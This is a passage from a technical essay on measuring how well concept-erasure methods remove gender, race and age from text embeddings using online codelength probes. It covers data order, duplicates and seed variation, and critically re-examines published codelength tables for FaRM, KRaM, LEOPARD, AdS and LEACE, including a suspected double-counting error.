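Finer cuts do not help while the probe is still overfitting, because its loss may be no better than the prior code's. An auditor can start with a larger first block, or switch from the prior code to the probe at a later cut. Spacing the cuts after that by a ratio of 1.25 takes four times the computing of a doubling schedule and removes most of the extra codelength that coarse blocks add. This is worth the extra computing for probes that train in seconds.

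Training one network continuously avoids cuts almost entirely. Bornschein and colleagues found that it gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch at each cut, except on CIFAR100 with a very large computing budget, where retraining gave the shorter code. They suspect the cause is a known problem with warm starts, in which a network already trained on part of the data ends up generalising less well. A continuously trained network also carries its history in its weights, so data order may affect it more than it affects a probe that restarts at every cut.

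### Sorted files

Datasets are often sorted, and an auditor who forgets to shuffle can get a very misleading codelength. Suppose a file lists 800 women and then 800 men, and the cuts come after 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. Every probe trains only on women. A Laplace estimate frozen after 800 women gives the label "man" a probability of 1/802, so each man's label takes 9.6 bits and the whole message takes about 7,800. If the estimate were updated after every label, the message would take 1,605 bits, whatever the order.

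Sorting by occupation can also distort the result. LEACE makes the average vectors of women and men match overall, but they may still differ among nurses. If the file starts with nurses, the first probes can learn that difference and save bits on the remaining nurses. They may then lose bits on other occupations, where the difference must point the other way on average to keep the overall means equal.

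Chronological order can be useful if the auditor wants to know whether someone with old biographies could predict gender in new ones. The codelength then depends partly on how well the probe adapts to changes over time. Bornschein and colleagues coded the locations of about 37 million photographs in the order people had taken them. Rehearsing mostly recent photographs gave the shortest codes, whereas on shuffled datasets rehearsing old and new examples almost equally worked best. It is therefore better to report chronological and shuffled codelengths separately than to average them.

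### Duplicates and repeated authors

A probe can exploit near-duplicates only if the two copies are in different blocks, so the spurious saving depends on both the data order and the block sizes. In the earlier example of 800 people with two biographies each, blocks that double in size separate about two-thirds of the pairs, while blocks that grow by a factor of 1.1 separate 95%. Switching from doubling to the slower growth could therefore raise the spurious saving from about 530 bits to 760 with the same eraser.

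Bornschein and colleagues argue that duplicates do not harm prequential evaluation. They imagine a photo collection with at least three copies of each picture. If a researcher holds out a random 10% as a test set, nearly every test picture also appears in the training data, so a model that only memorises pictures gets an almost perfect score. An online code penalises the same model because the model must predict the first copy of each picture before it has seen any other copy.

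That is a good reason to prefer the online code for choosing between models, but duplicates can still distort an erasure audit. If every biography appears three times, a memorising probe needs the full number of bits to encode the first copy's label but could need almost none for the other two. It could therefore save up to two-thirds of the bits used by the prior code, even when the vectors reveal nothing about new people.

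Removing exact copies is easy, but Bornschein and colleagues note that nobody can say exactly when two images are "essentially the same". The auditor can group texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, keep one from each group, and repeat the calculation with a stricter threshold. If the saving shrinks sharply, the probe was relying on repeated texts.

Data with several texts by the same author needs similar care. One person may have written dozens of the tweets in a collection, and a probe can recognise that person's style or favourite subjects. To keep each author's tweets in one block, the auditor can shuffle authors instead of tweets and place every cut between two authors. The codelength will then vary more from one order to another, because the independent units are now authors, and there are fewer authors than tweets.

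### Balanced blocks

A stratified shuffle removes one source of variation by giving every block the same proportion of each class. In the example with four labels, it would put a one and a zero in each half, so the frozen code would always take 4 bits. It also guarantees that the first probe trains on examples of every class. If 1% of people belong to a minority group, a random first block of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

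But a stratified order depends on the labels. If Bob knows that every block is half women, he can work out the last label in each block from the others. For 1,600 biographies in blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800, the number of possible label sequences falls from 2¹⁶⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁵⁷⁹. The auditor would have to subtract 21 bits, more than the 6 bits in the worked example, from any saving before applying the bound on lucky savings.

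Random shuffling is safer than a stratified order for the main result. If a class is rare, the auditor can make the first block larger. Stratified orders are still useful for comparing two erasers, because both codes benefit from them in much the same way.

### What the five seeds varied

When Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment in the five-seed check mentioned earlier, the ranking of ELMo's layers 1 and 2 by codelength stayed the same, but their ranking by accuracy changed. Layer 1 had higher accuracy with seed 1 (97.48% to 97.31%), while layer 2 had higher accuracy with seed 0 (97.48% to 97.38%).

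They do not state whether the seeds changed the order of the labels. Their description of the online code says that Alice and Bob agree on the model's "initial random seeds", which suggests that the seeds set the initial weights. Voita's (2020) blog post about the work, *mdl probes*, repeats the result without mentioning data order. The experiment is therefore evidence that codelength is stable under retraining, but it may not have tested reshuffling. This hardly matters for comparing layers 1 and 2, because layer 2's code is about 20% longer. But the code for erased vectors may be less than 1% shorter than the prior code, and data order could easily matter for a difference that small.

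Other researchers acknowledge the effect of order but don't isolate it. *Rissanen Data Analysis* lists the order of the examples, the initial weights and randomness during training as influences on codelength, and reports a mean and standard error over five seeds that combine all three. Whitney and colleagues warn that codelengths can vary a lot on small datasets, partly because of order. They average over random samples of the data, using eight samples for each point on their curves for handwritten digits and four for ELMo. Bornschein and colleagues shuffled each of their standard image datasets once and used that order for every method. Their confidence intervals in a separate experiment reflect different training settings.

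None of these experiments shows how much the codelength of erased vectors varies when only the data order changes. Quirke and Belrose reported a spread for erased images, but they estimated the loss on a separate validation set, so their figures do not isolate the effect of transmission order either.

A rough calculation shows how much the codelength is likely to vary between data orders. In the last block of the worked example, the probe is right 60% of the time and assigns each guess a probability of 0.6, so a correct guess takes 0.74 bits and a wrong one takes 1.32. Over 800 labels drawn at random from the 1,600, the total would have a standard deviation of about 6 bits even if the probe stayed the same. Retraining the probe for each order would add to this variation. A 6-bit saving from a single order is therefore no larger than the ordinary variation between orders.

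### Why two erasers can swap places

Whitney and colleagues criticise codelength because the ranking of two representations can depend on how many labels the researcher has. They compare a noisy copy of the label with the random bits from the earlier parity example.

Suppose eraser A leaves a copy of the gender label that is wrong for a random 10% of people, and eraser B leaves 768 random bits per person whose parity over a secret set of positions gives the gender. With A, each label takes h(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits to encode from the start, plus a few bits in total to learn the error rate. With B, the first 768 or so labels take 1 bit each, and later labels take 0 bits.

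| Labels | Codelength after eraser A (bits) | Codelength after eraser B (bits) | Eraser that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 235 | 500 | B |
| 1,000 | 469 | 768 | B |
| 10,000 | 4,690 | 768 | A |

For an eraser, a longer code is better. B ranks higher below about 1,640 labels, where 0.469 × n equals 768, and A ranks higher above that. In the distinction Marty and colleagues draw, B's code has a large fixed part and doesn't grow with the number of labels, while A's has almost no fixed part but grows with every label. The reversal also depends on the probe, because an ordinary neural probe would probably never learn B's rule, and the ranking would then stay the same.

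It happens with real representations as well. Whitney and colleagues computed codelengths for part-of-speech tags at ELMo's three layers, here in nats.

| ELMo layer | 461 labels | 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. Its vectors don't depend on context, which makes common words easy to learn but limits what a probe can eventually predict.

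Extra data does not always change a ranking. Bornschein and colleagues built each image from three handwritten digits, one in each color channel, and used only the red digit as the label. Networks given all three channels had codelengths hundreds of nats longer than a network given only the red one. This gap arose in the first 2,000 or so of 100,000 examples, after which all the networks predicted almost equally well. The gap between two erasers' codelengths can likewise come entirely from the early blocks.

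Whether an auditor sees a saving for a given eraser also depends on the number of labels, n. When the probe updated after every label, the leak of 0.04 bits per label gave a saving of 1,240 bits over 200,000 labels. Over 100,000 labels, the same leak would shorten the code by 4,000 bits, but training the probe would add about 6,380, making the code 2,380 bits longer than the prior code.

The running total at each cut between blocks helps detect changes in the result as the sample grows, without further training. With doubling blocks, a code for 100,000 labels contains the codes for the first 50,000, 25,000 and so on. If the savings of two erasers are converging, or if one eraser's later blocks have started to save bits, the auditor should not expect the present result to hold for a larger dataset.

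### Surplus description length

To remove the dependence on n, Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss, ε, and add up only the loss above it. If L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels, the surplus description length is

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where the sum runs over an unlimited supply of labels. On the learning curve, this is the area above a horizontal line at height ε. If the loss falls below the line and stays there, more labels add nothing.

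In the worked example, with a target of 0.25 bits, the original vectors have a surplus of 75 + 35 + 30 = 140 bits, and the probe reaches the target with 400 labels. The second set of vectors, from which the probe learned gender more slowly, has a surplus of 405 bits, and the probe needs 800 labels. On the erased vectors, the loss is still 0.97 bits at the end, so the auditor can report only that the surplus is more than 1,594 − 1,600 × 0.25 = 1,194 bits.

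Whitney and colleagues consider it an advantage that surplus description length gives only a lower bound when there is too little data for a judgement. With 461 labels and a target of 0.1 nats, they could give only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers. With 474,838 labels, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 still had not reached the target.

The measure has a serious limitation for erasure. If the target is below the conditional entropy H(Y | R), no probe can reach it and the surplus is infinite, which is what an eraser should achieve. But a finite dataset can only give a lower bound on the surplus, and from this bound alone the auditor cannot tell whether the target is unreachable or the probe simply needs more labels.

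The ranking also depends on the target loss ε. With ε at 0.1 bits, a probe never reaches the target after eraser A, and the surplus after eraser B is about 0.9 × 768 ≈ 690 bits, so A looks better. With ε at 0.5 bits, the surplus is a few bits after A and about 384 after B, so B looks better. The auditor still has to choose ε, but it has a practical meaning, since it is the loss at which the concept counts as recovered. An auditor who would object to a probe that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% probability to its predictions could set ε at 0.97 bits.

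### How many orders to use

Five seeds are common, but they give a poor estimate of the spread. For roughly bell-shaped results, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 35% with five runs, 24% with ten and 16% with twenty. Ten random orders are a reasonable minimum for a final result, and twenty are better if the mean saving is close to zero or two erasers have similar codelengths.

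The auditor should use the same ten orders for the original vectors and for every eraser. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends either using a common order or averaging over orders, and doing both is better. An order that gives a shorter codelength for one set of vectors will often do the same for the others, so differences within an order vary less than the codelengths. If two erasers' codelengths each have a standard deviation of 10 bits and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 6.3 bits.

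To separate the effect of order from that of training, the auditor can also keep one order fixed and repeat the run with five different initialisations. The auditor need not retune the probe each time. *Rissanen Data Analysis* chooses the probe's settings with the first seed and reuses them for the others.

The report should give the number of orders, the mean saving, its standard deviation and range, and the mean loss on each block. The mean saving is also valid evidence of a leak if the auditor fixes the orders in advance. Each order then defines a probability for every possible set of labels, and a mixture of the ten codes averages those probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the mixture's codelength is never greater than the mean of the ten codelengths, so the bound on lucky savings also applies to the mean saving. The ten savings should not be added together, because they all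 come from the same labels.

The spread in codelength across data orders describes one fixed set of people, so it is not a confidence interval for new people. In the last block of the worked example, reshuffling the same biographies gave a standard deviation of about 6 bits, but drawing 800 new biographies would give about 8 bits, even with the same probe. An auditor with enough data can measure this larger variation by coding several separate samples.

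## What published codelengths for debiased text representations show

Researchers have published codelengths for debiased text representations since 2021, mostly for gender, race and age. Codes much shorter than the uniform code have revealed bias that was not apparent from a model's behaviour or a probe's accuracy. After strong erasure, however, nearly all the published codes are much longer than the uniform code, and in that range a longer code is poor evidence that an eraser has removed more of the concept.

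### Debiased behaviour, biased vectors

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that were debiased through changes to their training. One of the tasks was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often solve this task with a shortcut, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share many words, and debiasing methods adjust the training so that the answers depend less on the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov probed the models' internal vectors and found that the more strongly a method had pushed a model away from the shortcut, the easier the shortcut was to extract.

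Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, made a similar comparison for gender. They debiased language models while fine-tuning them to predict occupations or to resolve coreference. They then measured the bias in the models' predictions and how much gender labels could be compressed given the models' vectors. Compression was a better indicator of debiasing than a standard test based on word associations. It also exposed superficial debiasing, where a model's predictions become fairer but gender remains easy to extract from its vectors. Training a new classifier on those vectors may bring the bias back.

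Both studies show that codelength is useful for detecting information that remains easy to learn. But neither tested an eraser in the strict sense, because the methods targeted predictions and did not directly constrain the vectors.

### Four ways to remove a concept

Four methods for removing demographic information from text vectors appear in the published comparisons.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained a "scrubber" network alongside two classifiers. One predicts the useful label, such as an occupation, from the scrubber's output, and the other, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the same output. Training adjusts the scrubber to make the first classifier accurate and the adversary's predictions uncertain. The team tested this method, Adversarial Scrubber (AdS), on eight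 datasets of dialogue, tweets and biographies, and reported codelengths alongside accuracy.

FaRM (Fairness-aware Rate Maximization) doesn't need an opponent. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, started from a formula for the number of bits needed to describe each vector in a set to within a precision ε:

R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ).

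Z holds n vectors of d numbers each. The formula gives a large value when the vectors point in many different directions. FaRM trains a network to make this value large within each class, so that women's vectors no longer resemble one another more than they resemble men's. The value is the number of bits needed to describe the vectors, whereas a codelength is the number needed to describe the labels.

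*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) introduced KRaM, which extends FaRM to concepts without classes, such as a percentage. KRaM replaces class membership with a measure of how similar two concept values are, and keeps the overall spread of the vectors roughly constant. The paper gives no codelengths, but it reports that a nonlinear probe's accuracy for gender in GloVe word vectors fell from 100% to 52.6% after erasure, compared with 50.2% for random vectors. For race in DIAL, a collection of tweets, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 54.0%.

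The published codelengths for KRaM come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who wrote their own versions of KRaM and FaRM to compare with their eraser, LEOPARD. LEOPARD projects the vectors onto a chosen number of dimensions, using the projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when they are identical. The "cascaded" version applies LEACE first. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information in the vectors.

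All the papers that report codelengths treat a longer code for the protected attribute as a sign of better erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger call codelength a reliable measure of erasure and cite Voita and Titov. Voita and Titov's experiments used random tags and randomised models, not erased vectors.

### When accuracy barely moves

Codelength adds the most information beyond accuracy when erasure is weak. The table shows some of Saillenfest and Lemberger's results for gender in BERT vectors of the biographies. They computed the codelengths on 100,000 biographies, for which the uniform code takes 100 kilobits (kbits).

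| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Codelength (kbits) | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 15.7 | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD, 750 dimensions | 98.4% | 31.0 | 79.6% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 750 dimensions | 97.1% | 48.7 | 79.1% |

LEACE lowered the nonlinear probe's accuracy by less than a point but made the code almost six times as long. The probe could still find gender, but it needed more labels to learn it. LEOPARD with 750 dimensions gave nearly the same accuracy as LEACE, with a code twice as long. Measuring only accuracy would have missed both differences in codelength.

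The same pattern appears for race in DIAL, where LEACE reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 84.5% and lengthened the code from 136.2 to 190.0 kbits. But this time the code after LEACE is longer than the uniform code for the roughly 160,000 labels, even though the probe still predicted race well.

### FaRM against LEOPARD on the biographies

After stronger erasure, accuracy and codelength rank the erasers differently.

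| Vectors | Dimensions left | Gender accuracy | Codelength (kbits) | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |

Chance accuracy for gender is 53.5%. LEOPARD with 50 dimensions ranks best of these erasers by accuracy, and FaRM ranks worst. FaRM ranks best by codelength, with a code 22% longer than LEOPARD's. Saillenfest and Lemberger accept the codelength ranking, writing that FaRM and KRaM outperform LEOPARD on this measure but preserve occupations less well.

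Accuracy is the better guide here. FaRM's 58.8% is 5.3 points above chance, far more than sampling error could explain on about 100,000 test biographies, so its vectors still contain information about gender. A calibrated probe that is equally confident in every guess would save about 1,900 bits over 100,000 labels at 58.8% accuracy, and about 130 bits at LEOPARD's 54.1%.

The longer code cannot offset that evidence. If an eraser removed gender completely, a probe that learned only the class frequencies would need about 99.6 kbits to encode the labels. Ranking erasers from the longest code to the shortest would therefore put perfect erasure, measured with a well-behaved probe, below all four rows.

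The effects on a later occupation classifier are also mixed. The typical gap between how reliably it recognised women and men in the same occupation was slightly smaller after FaRM (0.073) than after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions (0.082). But the gaps were more strongly correlated with the share of women in each occupation after FaRM (0.31) than after LEOPARD (0.008).

The comparison also depends on Saillenfest and Lemberger's version of FaRM. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's own version reduced gender accuracy to 55.6%, against a majority rate of 53.9%. They reported no codelength for that experiment, so nobody can tell whether the two rankings would still have differed.

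### Totals longer than guessing

None of the four codes in the last table is shorter than the uniform code, which needs no representation and no probe. The same is true of most published results after strong erasure.

| Dataset and concept | Labels | Uniform code (kbits) | Reported codelength (kbits) | Multiple of uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender (fine-tuned BERT) | 257,000 | 257 | AdS 449.5, FaRM 460.3 | 1.75, 1.79 |
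| PAN16 tweets, gender | 160,000 | 160 | AdS 313.9, FaRM 312.4 | 1.96, 1.95 |
| Biographies, gender (frozen BERT) | 100,000 | 100 | LEOPARD 193.5, KRaM 211.8, FaRM 236.9 | 1.94, 2.12, 2.37 |
| DIAL tweets, race | 160,000 | 160 | LEOPARD 309.0 to 311.3, KRaM 330.3, FaRM 335.8 | 1.93 to 2.10 |

The first two rows come from Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, who compared FaRM with AdS. PAN16 is a collection of tweets labeled with the author's gender and age. The other rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger.

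A codelength longer than that of guessing shows only that the probes' overhead exceeds the bits that information in the vectors could save. That information could be zero or several thousand bits, so the codelength cannot measure how much an eraser removed. Two erasers with different codelengths may differ only in how much overhead they cause.

Other rows in the same papers show that erasure is not the main reason for the excess. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also probed a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on PAN16 without any debiasing. The probe's F1 score for gender, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 15.1 points above the majority baseline, but the reported code was 267.6 kbits, about two-thirds longer than guessing. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's results, a probe could still predict gender with 93.4% accuracy after standard LEOPARD with 500 dimensions,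 but the code took 112.0 kbits for 100,000 labels. A probe that accurate should give a much shorter code than guessing unless it is extremely overconfident or learns very slowly.

### A factor of two

Some of the probes on PAN16 performed exactly at the majority baseline. A probe that has learned nothing and gives every class the same probability should need 1 bit per label for two classes and 2 bits for four, but the reported totals are consistently close to twice what these rates imply.

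| Result at or near the majority baseline | Labels | Uniform code (bits per label) | Twice the uniform code (units of 1,024 bits) | Reported codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaRM, PAN16 gender | 160,000 | 1 | 312.5 | 312.4 |
| FaRM, PAN16 age | 160,000 | 1 | 312.5 | 312.6 |
| FaRM, PAN16 age, erased together with gender | 120,000 | 1 | 234.4 | 234.3 and 234.6 |
| FaRM, PAN16 gender, erased together with age | 120,000 | 1 | 234.4 | 234.2 and 234.2 |
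| FaRM, PAN16 four age–gender groups | 120,000 | 2 | 468.8 | 468.0 and 467.7 |

The pairs of figures come from two versions of FaRM that erase both attributes at once. Every reported total is within 0.3% of the prediction.

A program could produce this factor by counting labels more than once under the usual block schedule. Voita and Titov's blocks end at points ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the labels, and these end points add up to about 200%. If a program multiplied each probe's average loss by the number of all labels up to the end of the next block, instead of only the number in that block, it would count roughly 200% of the data and double the total. A program that tested each probe on all those labels, including the ones it had trained on, would do the same.

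This is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither paper confirms it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's README for the public FaRM repository lists commands for the debiasing experiments but none for computing a codelength, so it does not settle the question either.

Several other explanations fit less well:

- **The logarithm's base.** Natural logarithms would make a total smaller, not larger.
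- **Overconfident probes.** Overconfidence can lengthen a code by any amount, so it would be a strange coincidence if it always added exactly 100%, for two classes and for four.
- **A separate yes-or-no output for each class.** Adding the losses of two such outputs would give 2 bits per label for two equally common classes. For four classes it would give 4 × h(0.25) ≈ 3.25 bits, or a total of about 380 units of 1,024 bits. The reported totals are about 468.
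- **An eraser fitted on the coded labels.** This can lengthen a code, but the amount depends on the dimensions and the probe, and it would not stop at a factor of two.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's results look similar. For 100,000 biographies, twice the uniform code is 195.3 units of 1,024 bits, and LEOPARD's codelengths level off at 193.5. For the 160,000 DIAL labels, twice the uniform code is 312.5 units, and LEOPARD's longest code is 311.3. Saillenfest and Lemberger may have used the same program as the earlier papers, or one that behaves the same way.

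If the inference is right, it changes what the AdS result for the biographies means. At face value, the AdS codelength of 449.5 kbits is 75% longer than guessing would take. Under the inference, it should be compared with twice the uniform code for 257,000 labels, which is 502.0 units of 1,024 bits. The AdS code would then be about 10% shorter than guessing, so the probe would have found a substantial amount of gender information. FaRM's 460.3 would be about 8% shorter. The fine-tuned model without any debiasing had a codelength of 448.9, almost the same as AdS, although AdS reduced the probe's advantage over the majority baseline from 8.3 to 3.1 F1 points.

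Halving the published totals is not a reliable correction. It would be nearly right if the program had counted the loss on new labels twice, but wrong if the program had included labels from the probe's training data, which a probe usually predicts better than new ones.

### What the factor does not explain

In Saillenfest and Lemberger's comparison, the codelengths for FaRM and KRaM exceed even the doubled uniform code. For the biographies, FaRM's 236.9 is 21% above it and KRaM's 211.8 is 8% above. This is most likely because their probes made confident mistakes, as probes trained on few labels tend to do.

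The number of dimensions may also affect the codelengths. In the biography vectors, FaRM left 759 dimensions, KRaM left 593 and the strongest cascaded version of LEOPARD left 50. The codelengths follow the same order, as they would if probes with more weights to learn needed extra bits. The order also holds for DIAL, where FaRM left 264 dimensions, KRaM 168 and LEOPARD 15. It does not hold for the GloVe word vectors, where cascaded LEOPARD with 125 dimensions has a longer code than FaRM with 295, at 30.4 kbits against 25.3.

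The probe settings don't clearly support the overconfidence explanation either. For their accuracy tests, Saillenfest and Lemberger used small neural networks from the scikit-learn library, with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 512 examples and at most 20 passes through the data. If they used the same settings for the codelengths, a probe trained on 100 labels would make at most 20 updates. With the library's default optimiser, each update changes a weight by about 0.0001, so the probe could hardly become overconfident. Probes trained on later blocks make many more updates, but without the loss on each block, readers cannot tell which blocks the extra bits came from. The supplement does not list a penalty on large weights, but the library applies a weak one by default.

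GloVe provides another warning against treating longer codes as better erasure:

| Dimensions kept by cascaded LEOPARD | Accuracy, two classes | Codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 51.8% | 30.4 |
| 75 | 50.7% | 34.1 |
| 50 | 50.4% | 34.0 |
| 25 | 50.1% | 25.9 |

Going from 50 dimensions to 25 leaves accuracy at chance but shortens the code by 24%. By Saillenfest and Lemberger's interpretation, gender has become easier to extract. A simpler explanation is that a probe with 25 inputs has fewer weights to learn and so wastes fewer bits. The standard version shows the same effect, with the code falling from 28.3 to 19.3 kbits as accuracy falls from 54.1% to 51.1%.

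It is also unclear which GloVe labels were coded. The uniform code takes 17.1 kbits for the male-biased, female-biased and neutral words together, or 7.2 kbits without the neutral words. The codelengths in the table are above both figures, and doubling either figure does not reproduce all of them.

Two codelengths for AdS on PAN16 in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's comparison are hard to reconcile. Age takes 231.5 kbits, but the four combinations of age and gender take only 118.5 kbits. Each combination includes the age, so sending age alone should never take more than 118.5 kbits. A poor probe for age could in principle produce this result, but the two figures more likely come from different amounts of data or different calculations.

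On DIAL, FaRM left a race probe within 0.3 F1 points of the majority baseline both when the model's main task was predicting sentiment and when it was detecting mentions of other users. The two erasures are equally successful by F1, but the codelengths were 296.5 kbits for sentiment and 324.8 kbits for mentions. The gap of 28 kbits could reflect faint information that F1 doesn't capture, differences in the number of labels, or wasted bits.

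### Small differences and missing spreads

Even without these problems, many of the published differences would be too small to interpret. Saillenfest and Lemberger average their accuracies over five runs and report the spread, but they give a single codelength for each eraser, with no spread. Standard LEOPARD's codelength for the biographies falls from 112.0 to 110.7 kbits when the number of dimensions drops from 500 to 450, even though gender accuracy also falls. Random variation of a kilobit or more would explain this, and could also reorder the strongest LEOPARD versions, whose codelengths range from 192.2 to 193.5 kbits.

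Such small differences can mislead, as the PAN16 results show. The probe scored 4.9 F1 points above the majority baseline on the AdS vectors and exactly at the baseline on FaRM's, yet AdS has a gender code 1.5 kbits longer, which would make it the better eraser by codelength alone. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi sensibly describe the two codelengths as comparable.

These tables show that all four methods make demographic attributes much harder for the tested probes to predict, as accuracy also shows. Codelength adds useful detail about a weak eraser if the code is still much shorter than the uniform code, as it is for LEACE on the biographies but not on DIAL. The codelength rankings do not establish which of the strongest erasers leaves the least information behind.

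### Reading a table of codelengths

Newer work on text vectors has moved away from codelength, and the 2026 papers by Akbari et al., Simai et al. and Avitan et al. do not report it. Omitting codelengths avoids the problems above but hides changes in how quickly a probe can learn the concept, such as the sixfold rise after LEACE.

A reader who comes across a table of codelengths can check it in a few minutes:

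1. Find the number of labels coded, n, and the number of classes, K. The number may differ from the size of the training set, as it does for Saillenfest and Lemberger's biographies.
2. Compute n log₂ K and, for unbalanced classes, the prior code. Check whether the table uses bits or nats, and whether a kilobit means 1,000 bits or 1,024.
3. Look at the original vectors and the weakest erasers. If a probe is highly accurate but its code is longer than guessing, suspect the calculation or the probe before crediting the eraser.
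4. Find a result with accuracy exactly at chance. Its codelength should be close to the prior code, apart from overfitting. A total close to two or three times that length suggests that the program counted some labels more than once.
5. Ignore the ranking of any erasers whose codes are longer than the prior code. Compare their accuracy on new data instead, or their losses on the last block if the paper reports them.
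6. Check how many dimensions each eraser leaves and whether the researchers fitted it on the labels they coded. Either can change the codelength without changing how much the vectors reveal about new people.
7. Treat small differences as ties unless the paper gives a spread over several runs.
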